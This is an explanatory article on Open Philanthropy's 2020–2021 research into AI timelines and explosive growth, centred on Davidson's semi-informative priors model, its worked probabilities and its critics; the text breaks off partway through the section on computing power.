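# Open Philanthropy's research on AI timelines and explosive economic growth

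## What did Open Philanthropy want to know about AI timelines, and why?

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Between June 2020 and June 2021, its researchers published five long reports on when artificial intelligence might match people at most mental work and how that would affect the world economy. Estimates of when such AI will arrive are called "AI timelines". A timeline is considered short if it gives a substantial chance of arrival within about two decades.

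Open Philanthropy wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive because it was already funding work to reduce its dangers, and how much priority that work deserved depended partly on the timing. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had made a guess in 2016, based mostly on private conversations.

### How the organisation chose its causes

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

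Advisers often told Tuna to give to causes she felt connected to. In an interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy ran, she accepted that approach as valid but thought that if every major donor followed it, philanthropy would miss some of its biggest chances to help. So the founders paid a research staff to compare causes before choosing any. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), staff ask how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply (importance), how much philanthropic money it already attracts (neglectedness), and how much progress more money could bring (tractability). The resulting list is an unusual mix of malaria vaccine trials, campaigns for farm animals, zoning reform, pandemic preparedness, and AI.

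By late 2025 the organisation had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. The new name came with a plan to serve other donors too. Those donors provided over $100 million of its giving in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The organisation published all its timelines research under the old name.

### Why a date changes the value of a grant

Suppose a funder has money for one grant, which could buy malaria nets, set up a network that watches for new diseases, or train AI safety researchers. The nets save roughly the same number of lives whatever happens in AI. The disease network is useful as soon as it runs, since a pandemic could start in any year. Suppose the nets and the disease network are each worth 5 points.

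The training grant, by contrast, helps only if the researchers are working, with skills that still apply, when dangerous systems appear. Suppose it is worth 50 points if advanced AI arrives within twenty years and 2 points if it arrives later, when methods will have changed and other donors will have stepped in. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the grant is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 points, more than the nets. With a 1% chance, it is worth about 2.5 points, less than the nets. The two are equally valuable when the chance is a little over 6%. These figures are invented, and a fuller version would allow for AI that arrives too soon for the training to help at all. But they show how a disagreement over whether the chance is 1% or 10% can decide which grant a funder makes.

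Karnofsky reasoned similarly. He had long thought AI risk was important and neglected, but his main doubt was whether it was tractable. He had argued that early technical work would probably be irrelevant by the time powerful AI existed, because the methods would have changed. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he explained that this argument had become much weaker because he now saw a real chance of powerful AI arriving within twenty years and had come across technical problems worth working on whenever it arrived.

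Karnofsky thought twenty years was an urgent timeline for a philanthropist, because foundations often do their best work by supporting a field for decades before it produces results. He also said that if the chance of arrival within twenty years had been negligible, AI would still have been one of the organisation's causes, but a lower priority than he planned to make it that year.

### The 2016 statement

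Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete tests, including AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages, and AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that would bring about a change of that size.

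Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually a stricter idea than transformative AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defined it as a computer program, or a collection of them, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A system that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world, which would make it transformative AI, but it would not be AGI if it were hopeless at other things.

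Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

Some of the support was public, including a 2014 survey in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked leading AI researchers by what year they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave the survey little weight because he suspected that people had answered without much thought and that enthusiasts were more likely to take part. He also looked at forecasts of when affordable computers would match the processing power of the brain. He noted that they might already have done so, but that this was little help in predicting when anyone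 would write the software.

Recent progress mattered more. In a yearly image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo had won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players. Both results relied on deep learning, a general technique for fitting very complex models to data, which suggested that a few broad methods might achieve a lot.

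Karnofsky relied mostly, though, on conversations with three young machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others had been drafting a list of "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. Karnofsky came away thinking that the list was not clearly long, and that no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

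He acknowledged that the three were friends of his, early in their careers and not a representative sample of the field, and that the list was unpublished. He did not expect the post to convince anyone who lacked similar advisers. But he would not have given every bold prediction odds this high. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5% or less. He also named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems, or lower odds from the researchers who drew it up.

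Still, it is uncomfortable that Karnofsky's estimate relied mainly on inputs no outsider could inspect. He gave the least weight to the survey and the hardware trends, which a reader could check.

### From a guess to a research programme

In response, the organisation set up a team. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced "worldview investigations", a programme under Nick Beckstead that would identify debatable beliefs behind the choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036, the end of the twenty-year period in the 2016 statement. He wrote that it would be a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's mind.

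The research went slowly because the questions spanned several fields and fitted none, so each analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any. The team began with a range of questions about AI risk and then dropped all but one. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky described the remaining question as whether there was a strong case for a "reasonable likelihood" of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. This is narrower than the question of when transformative AI will arrive, but a funder deciding how to rank a cause may only need to know whether the probability is above some threshold.

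Open Philanthropy divided its giving into "near-termist" causes, such as GiveWell's top charities, and "long-termist" ones, which aim to improve how civilisation fares in the long run and include AI. In the same review, Karnofsky called the investigations crucial for deciding how to split money between the two and for ranking long-termist causes.

### Some terms the reports share

Someone planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling. This is the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case. They can also ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, which is the outside view, a forecast from the record of comparable cases. Karnofsky's advisers, who listed unsolved problems, were taking the inside view of AI. Someone taking the outside view would ask how often researchers have achieved such ambitious goals, and how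 long it took them.

A prior is the probability a person assigns to something before considering a body of evidence. If one in a hundred patients with a certain cough has pneumonia, a doctor starts with a prior of 1% and revises it when the X-ray comes back. The prior matters most when the later evidence is weak or people dispute what it means, and both were true of the evidence about AI in 2020.

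The usual unit of computing power is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one basic piece of arithmetic by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, noted that a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s.

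Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) used "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30% a year, at which the economy would double every two or three years.

### The five reports

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) came first. Roodman asked whether the mathematical shape of past growth holds any clue to the future, a line of analysis that he said had "caught our attention" at Open Philanthropy. He did not say who, if anyone, had requested the work. Joseph Carlsmith's study of the brain grew out of arguments suggested by Amodei, by then a technical adviser to the organisation. Carlsmith broadened the project a good deal and stressed that the conclusions were his own.

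Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's numbers to estimate when training transformative AI would become feasible. She released the work for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that the figures were still changing. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* that Open Philanthropy had asked for the work, and that it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

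Tom Davidson wrote the other two, thanking Beckstead for prompting the report on priors and Karnofsky for prompting the one on growth.

| Report | Date | Question | Headline number | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 15 June 2020 | Where does the long-run pattern of economic growth lead? | 2047, the median year in which GWP becomes infinite in the model | No one named |
| Carlsmith | 8 September 2020 | How much computing power is enough to do what the brain does? | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more likely than not | Arguments from Amodei |
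| Cotra | 18 September 2020 (draft) | When will it be feasible to train transformative AI? | 50% chance by 2052 | Open Philanthropy, by Alexander's account |
| Davidson, on priors | 25 March 2021 | How likely is AGI by 2036, before looking at how close AI seems? | 8% | Beckstead |
| Davidson, on growth | 17 June 2021 | Could growth reach 30% a year this century? | At least a 10% chance that AI causes it | Karnofsky |

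Two of the numbers are easy to misread. Roodman took the result of infinite output as a sign that the growth process is unstable, and did not believe it would happen. Carlsmith's figure of about ten of those $10,000 chips is for the hardware to run a system as capable as the brain. He wrote that creating the system is a substantial further challenge.

Economic history belongs in this group because Cotra's report defined transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by about 20–30% a year. If economists had strong grounds to expect 3% growth until 2100, they would also have strong grounds to reject her forecast. Davidson set out to see whether they did, because Cotra's probabilities looked very high for such an extraordinary claim.

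Only the report on priors used 2036 as its main test year, which Davidson said made his result easier to compare with Karnofsky's statement. Davidson's 8% is slightly below Karnofsky's "at least 10%", but he was estimating the probability of AGI, a harder target than Karnofsky's, and more than four of Karnofsky's twenty years had already passed without it. He had also deliberately excluded the kind of evidence that had influenced Karnofsky most, the judgement of people who knew the state of the technology. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave probabilities from 1%, the minimum Karnofsky was highly confident of, to 18%.

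## How can a history of failure give a probability for AGI?

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, where most histories of AI research begin. Once a year, this person learns from a note how many AI researchers there are, how much computing power they used, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about chess programs, image recognition or language models. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

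People who follow AI closely disagree about how far the field has come and which steps remain. Davidson chose this artificial set-up because he wanted a prior that someone could hold before taking a side.

The simplest version of the calculation ignores the researchers and the computers and counts only the years.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by attempts gives 100%, even if you have seen only three sunrises. The same method gives AGI a probability of zero, because there have been no successes in 64 years, but it would also have given zero for every past invention before someone first made it.

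Laplace assumed instead that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that we start out with no idea what p is. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then we revise. If the true chance is p, the probability of N failures in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, so after N failures each value of p keeps a weight in proportion to (1 − p)ᴺ. High values lose almost all their weight, because they would have produced a success early on. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

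∫ p(1 − p)ᴺ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/[(N + 1)(N + 2)] ÷ 1/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 2)

An easy way to remember the result is to imagine adding two observations to the real ones, one success and one failure. After N real failures, that makes one success in N + 2 observations. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also uses this method.

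For AGI, each calendar year counts as a trial. The 64 years from 1957 to 2020 were all failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

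The rule gives implausible results when applied to the start of the field, at Dartmouth in 1956. With N = 0, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, so the first-year figure was too high even given what people knew in 1956. The rule also gives only a 1 in 65 chance that the field would go its first 64 years without AGI, which is what happened.

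The figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of success within the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

Davidson traced both problems to the 50% that the rule gives to the first trial, whatever the trial is. He compared using the rule to guessing how long a building will last knowing only that it has stood for a month. Laplace's rule gives about another month, but we already know that most buildings last much longer. Similarly, we had reasons to expect AGI to be hard before anyone tried to build it. Leaving those reasons out makes the forecast for 1957 far too high and also inflates the 20% for 2036, though by less.

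### Davidson's version

Davidson kept Laplace's trials but let the user choose four things that Laplace's rule had fixed. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count. The trial definition is the unit of effort that counts as one trial, here one calendar year.

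Mathematically, he replaced Laplace's flat distribution over p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the flat one. Such a curve behaves as if we had already seen α successes and β failures. These are the "virtual" observations, and they give a first-trial probability of α/(α + β). Each real failure adds one to the failures, so after n of them the expected chance of success on the next trial, E(p), is α/(α + β + n). Writing γ for one over the first-trial probability, this becomes:

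E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

Laplace's rule is the special case with γ = 2 and α = 1.

Suppose you land in a foreign country and see no rain for ten days. If you initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, your estimate should fall to 1/12. If you expected a desert and started at 1/50, it should fall only to 1/60. The drier you expected the country to be, the less a dry spell should change your estimate. This matters a great deal for AGI, because past failures to build it should lower a small initial estimate only slightly.

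Davidson also had to choose the number of virtual successes, α. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With α = 0.1, fifty years of failure reduce the yearly chance to 1/600. Davidson thought this drop far too large, since fifty failures are not very surprising at a yearly chance of 1/100. With α = 10, even a hundred years of failure reduce it only to 1/110, which he thought too small a drop. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

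Davidson credited two of his academic reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with connecting this choice to reference classes, or groups of comparable cases. If AGI clearly belonged with one group of projects that had all proved about equally hard, we could be confident about its difficulty and use more virtual successes. If it resembles several groups that differ widely, we should use fewer. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, halving α from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

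### From one year to sixteen

With α = 1, the sum for any number of years is short. After n failures, the next trial fails with probability 1 − 1/(γ + n), which is (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n). Multiply together m of these, with n rising by one each time, and the terms cancel as they did for Laplace. What remains is the probability that all m trials fail, (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore:

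m/(γ + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central first-trial probability was 1/300, so γ = 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. He combined this calculation, which counts years, with others based on researchers and computing power to get his headline figure of 8%.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 is easier to judge over a long period. For someone in 1956, it implies a 25% chance of AGI within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years, by 2255. It also implies an 82% chance of no AGI in the first 64 years. Someone who held this view would not have been surprised by the field's record, and so would have had little reason to change their view.

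The past failures change the estimate only a little. Without them (n = 0), the chance of success in sixteen years is 16/315, or 5.1%. Including 64 years of failure lowers it to 4.2%.

This undercuts a common argument for dismissing AGI, that people have tried for decades and failed. A sceptic whose first-trial probability is 1/1000 gets a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036 before counting the failures and 1.5% after, so nearly all of the scepticism comes from the starting assumption. Davidson concluded that a figure below about 5% must come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures lower optimists' estimates much more. However high their first-trial probability, they get no more than 20% by 2036 after counting 64 failed years and one virtual success.

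### Why the estimate falls while AI advances

Suppose 2026 ends without AGI. There have then been 70 failures, and 10 years remain until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those 10 years is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 10/379, which is 2.6%.

The denominator is the same as before, because each year that passes adds one to the failures and takes one from the years remaining. For a fixed deadline, the estimate therefore falls in proportion to the time left. Almost all of the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from the shorter time left. The chance of AGI in the following year has fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance over a new sixteen-year period, to the end of 2042, is still 4.2% after rounding.

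Nothing that AI systems did in those six years can raise the figure either, because the person in isolation learns only whether AGI exists. A year in which the best program can barely write a sentence and a year in which it does most of a scientist's work both count as one failure. Davidson listed this consequence of the design among the framework's weaknesses, adding that for some people the excluded evidence is the most important there is. The 2.6% is therefore a poor guide for anyone who has followed AI's progress, and the formula's estimate gets further from what an informed person should believe the longer AI advances without quite reaching AGI.

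In 2021, Davidson was more worried that the framework's forecasts for the next few years were too high, because the systems of the day were clearly far from AGI. He suggested treating those years as failures in advance. If we rule out AGI through 2025, the calendar-year estimate falls to 11/379, or 2.9%, and his combined estimate falls from 8% to 4.6%. The formula has no equivalent adjustment for signs that AGI is near, so a reader who thinks AI has come close to AGI has to raise the estimate separately.

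### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chose 1/300 by considering what each of four reference classes implied about AGI's difficulty. He thought all four arguments were fairly weak, and that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more.

Davidson put the most trust in the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. Such fields have a strong record, and he listed eleven examples, which took a median of 75 years. He argued that it would be unreasonable to give AI research less than a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims within a century, which puts the first-trial probability above 1/3000. An optimistic reading gives a 50% chance within fifty years, or a first-trial probability of about 1/50. But his list contains only successes,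 and fields that failed are easier to forget. Allowing for this, his conservative reading was a 25% chance within a century, which gives the 1/300 figure.

Next he checked whether the same reasoning would predict too many other transformative technologies. Researchers in 2020 were trying to build many things that could transform the world. If each had a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade, but they do not. Davidson supposed that there were ten such projects and that the expected number to succeed in ten years was below 0.5. This gave an upper limit of 1/100, and a stricter version gave 1/300. He thought the check was highly relevant in principle, but he had very little confidence in the numbers.

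A third comparison is based on AGI's likely impact. Developments that transform work and society are rare, and AGI must be less likely in any year than the whole class of such developments. Davidson assumed that history contains two of them and that their chance in a given year depends on how much technology advances that year. This gave an upper limit of 1/130 on the annual probability of AGI. He found this somewhat informative, but history may offer little basis for the estimate, since there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

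The best data came from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. Davidson trusted this class least, because he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI. Joe Halpern, another of the academic reviewers, was less dismissive and thought the data were some evidence of how often breakthroughs happen, whatever kind AGI needs.

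Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine the classes. He leaned towards the higher end, and thought anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. The table shows the result of each choice, assuming one virtual success and a start in 1956. The first row is Laplace's rule.

| First-trial probability | Chance that the first 64 years all fail | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, if 2026 ends without it |
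|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 98% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Varying this one input within the range Davidson thought defensible changes the probability of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%. A funder could therefore conclude that the chance is nearer 1% or nearer 10%, depending on the value they choose.

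Two of the four classes give only upper limits. The conjectures give a point estimate, but Davidson trusted it least. Only the record of ambitious research fields gives a lower limit, so the case that the chance is not negligible depends mainly on how similar AI is to those fields. The 1/1000 at the bottom of his preferred range is a judgement and does not come from any of the four classes.

Davidson had another reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. AGI might be impossible, and each failure should make us think that more likely. Suppose we give impossibility a 20% chance in 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise that chance to 23%, and allowing for impossibility lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With 1/10, the failures raise it to 67%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 18% to 5.9%. So someone who started out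 very optimistic should now think AGI is probably impossible. Davidson found that implausible, and took it as a strong reason to stay below 1/20 and a weak one to stay below 1/100.

### Is research like buying lottery tickets?

The formula assumes that every year has the same, unknown chance of producing AGI. One reader called this assumption "obvious nonsense" in a comment on the LessWrong forum, where Epoch AI had posted its explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. The reader argued that the first attempts at any particular invention have essentially no chance of success, and that later attempts do little better until the prerequisites are in place, after which success becomes almost inevitable.

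Another commenter answered with Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for the filament of a light bulb until carbonised cotton worked. Each material had some chance of working, and Edison would have succeeded early if he had happened to try cotton early. The critic replied that Edison's trials came at the end of a much longer history. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light. Humphry Davy made a short-lived one in the early nineteenth century, and the first patent came some forty years before Edison's bulb.

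Both readers had a point, but about different lengths of time. A constant chance of success describes Edison's workshop fairly well but the whole history of electric light badly. For AGI, it is hard to know whether the years from 1956 to 2036 are more like the workshop or the whole history.

Davidson accepted that the assumption was unrealistic and also built models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. When he set such a model to give the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years as the simple one, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other after about fifty years. By then, only one step might remain, and a person in isolation cannot tell whether it does.

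He also tried changing the curve. If we learned nothing about AGI's difficulty from 64 years of failure, a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give 5.2% by 2036 instead of 4.2%. He concluded that the answer depends mainly on the inputs and that the choice of curve would change it by less than a factor of two, though he said this conclusion was not watertight.

This is a good defence of the number as a prior, but it depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Davidson worked out a case in which we know that several independent steps are left, each with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2 and 64 years of failure. With one step left, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. With two it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%, although the chance of completing all three by 2120 is still 22%. Even this example assumes that success on one step is not evidence about the others. If researchers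 had started with 1,000 steps and finished 997, the calculation would give no higher probability of completing the last three.

Halpern thought the report gave too little attention to such changes. He pointed out that someone would have to work out the inputs again after each breakthrough. A government hostile to AI research could come to power, or one country could attack another to stop it getting AGI first. He suspected that ten clever people would think of more factors that Davidson had missed. He still called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, though he would not bet money on its conclusions.

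### When was the first trial?

The critic on LessWrong also doubted that a "first trial" for AGI means anything, and questioned why trials should be counted from 1956. Philosophers were trying to represent thought as a system of symbols in the seventeenth century, and Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s.

Davidson argued that the start date matters less than it seems. Someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and sees ten failures ends up with the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none. Moving the start back is therefore the same as choosing a lower first-trial probability for 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.1% if trials start in 1945 and 4.8% if they start in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the brain's.

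Very early start dates can lower the estimate more. People have tried to automate their work for as long as there have been societies, so one could start in 5000 BC. That adds almost 7,000 failures and cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. But this counts a year in the Bronze Age as one trial, the same as 1990. Davidson weighted each year by how much technology advanced in it, using French income per person as a rough measure. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then came to only 139 trials, and the estimate rose to 3.1%. Weighting by population gave 2.9%, and weighting by economic growth gave 2.7%.

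So the "first trial" is largely a bookkeeping device, and the user really has to supply a belief about a longer period, such as the chance of success in a century of serious work. The same approach solves the problem of units. If we fix the chance of success over the first twenty years and derive the first-trial probability from it, switching from years to months makes no real difference.

The method still relies on a little hindsight. Davidson's favourite reference class applies only to serious fields, and in 1956 nobody knew that AI would become one. He therefore supposed that someone tells the person in isolation that it did. This is sensible, but it means the person learns one piece of good news about AI and not the rest.

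### Would other comparisons give other answers?

Davidson said he chose his four reference classes because he could get numbers out of them, not because they were the most relevant. His reviewers suggested others, including wild ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, and the time between the first idea of a technology and its arrival, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson did not work out what these would imply. The first includes many failures, so it would presumably lower the estimate.

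He gave three reasons for not treating AGI like alchemy: most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, human beings show that general intelligence can exist, and a large field is trying to build it. For the philosopher's stone, he would use an earlier start, a lower first-trial probability and more weight on impossibility. These differences are reasonable, but the user has to choose them, and nothing in the formula stops someone who finds AGI as fanciful as alchemy from entering the same low numbers for it.

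The judgements are also too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. Davidson acknowledged that his reference classes might have led him to the same figures if he had defined AGI as something slightly easier or harder to achieve.

Economist Robin Hanson complained that such choices were hard for a reader to find. Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, contrasted papers that set out their assumptions at the start with those whose readers "are forced to dig deep". He wrote this three months before the report was published, and the published version does begin with a summary of its inputs. But much of the reasoning behind 1/300, the number that most needs checking, is in separate supplementary documents.

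Davidson called his forecast an outside view, though he admitted in a footnote that he was stretching the term slightly. Only one of his four classes, mathematical conjectures, has a measured frequency. For the other three, he combined a few historical examples with intuitions about what would be unreasonable to believe. He excluded surveys of AI researchers and extrapolations of AI progress, which some forecasters would also call outside views.

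The label matters because it can make readers trust a number too much. An informed guess about how AI compares with a handful of other fields deserves less trust than a base rate from hundreds of similar projects, even when the same formula processes both. Epoch AI later reviewed a range of timeline models and rated Davidson's the best outside-view model, without endorsing its conclusions. The outside-view models in that review generally predicted later arrival than the inside-view ones. Part of that gap may come from what outside-view models leave out.

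### What a single probability hides

Halpern's main objection, which would apply even if Davidson had chosen every input well, is that a single probability for AGI by 2036 doesn't show how confident we are in it. We would give heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin we know to be fair and for a coin we know nothing about, though we are far more confident in the answer for the fair coin. Halpern wanted a set of probability distributions, each with a weight, and a rule for making decisions that takes the lack of confidence into account.

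In his reply, Davidson showed with a toy example that this could change what a funder should do. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and that not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far away under four of five equally plausible distributions and near under the fifth. The expected value of investing is then 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so a funder who maximises expected value should not invest.

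Halpern preferred a rule that keeps the worst possible regret as small as it can be, where regret is the gap between what you get and the best you could have got. The regret is 1 if the funder invests and AGI is far away, and 2 if the funder does not invest and AGI is near, so under this rule the funder should invest.

Davidson left such questions out because answering them would have meant modelling the possible actions and their value as well as the dates, but he thought they were worth further work. The example supports Halpern's view that a probability of AGI by 2036 is of limited interest by itself, since two funders could agree on every input in the table and still make different grants.

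## What changes when progress is counted in researchers and computing power?

Counting in calendar years gives 1957, when only a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when 22,400 researchers published in the field. But the person in isolation also receives yearly notes on researchers and computing power, so Davidson repeated the calculation with two other kinds of trial. One is a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years, the total time people have spent on AI research so far. The other is a 1% rise in the computation used for the largest training run, the process of fitting a model to data.

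| One trial is | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The new trials give higher figures because both inputs have been growing unusually fast, so many trials fit into the years before 2036.

### Why one trial is a percentage

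Davidson objected to the simpler method of counting each researcher-year as a trial, because he thought its forecast was far too confident for someone who has little idea how hard AGI is. If research grows by 11% a year, the total done so far doubles in under seven years, so the last seven years contain more work than all the earlier ones together. Nearly all the chance of AGI would then fall within a period of about twenty years. This method also has the strange result that after a thousand years of growing effort and no AGI, the next year would look as promising as ever.

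Percentages fit the history of research better. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady rate, so each further percentage gain took more people than the last. The economist Charles Jones described this with a model in which A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

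Here δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. The historical evidence suggests that φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time gives a relation between technology and R, the researcher-years so far:

A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k is a constant

Every 1% rise in research (R) therefore raises technology (A) by a fixed percentage. If φ is 0.5, for instance, m is 2 and 1% more research improves technology by 2.01%.

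To get from technology to AGI, Davidson also assumed that each 1% rise in the level of AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each 1% rise in R does too. Jones's model doesn't help justify this assumption. Under this assumption, AGI might need ten times as much research as we have done, or a thousand times, and we can't tell which.

### From years to researchers

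Few people have any intuition about how likely a 1% rise in research is to produce AGI, so Davidson converted the first-trial probability he had already argued for, 1/300 per calendar year. He took 4.3% a year as the normal growth rate of a research field, based on the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He then chose the new first-trial probability so that the forecast would match the calendar-year one if AI research had grown at exactly 4.3% a year. Faster growth raises the forecast probability of AGI.

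The calendar-year formula is easier to reuse in a slightly different form. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next m trials, after n failures, is

m/(M + n + m)

where M is the number of trials by which someone at the start would have given AGI a 50% chance. For calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/300, M is 299.

A typical field, growing at 4.3% a year, completes ln(1.043)/ln(1.01), or about 4.2, trials a year. AI, which Davidson estimated was growing at 11%, completes 10.5. One year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure become 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, against 4.2% before. The chance rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because the years of past failure are scaled up too.

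The 11% annual growth rate comes from the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years. Papers are only a stand-in for researchers. Growth estimates from other sources range from 3% to 21%, which would put the probability between 3.2% and 11%.

The 4.3% is harder to defend. It is an average over all US research, so big, mature fields carry the most weight, and small fields may well grow faster. Ideally it would be the growth rate of the fields Davidson had in mind when he settled on 1/300. Those were successful fields with ambitious goals, which probably attracted people quickly. He also tried 8.6%, at the high end of the growth rates of individual fields. That gives 5.1% by 2036, which removes most of the increase over the calendar-year figure.

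### Comparing computing power with research

Davidson would have liked to count all the computation that AI researchers used. That is hard to measure, so he counted only the largest single training run to date. A new trial therefore occurs only when a training run uses more computation than any before it.

He started the count from the amount of computation one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹. The largest training run was for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. Together, the lower price and the bigger budget increased computation by 17.7 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

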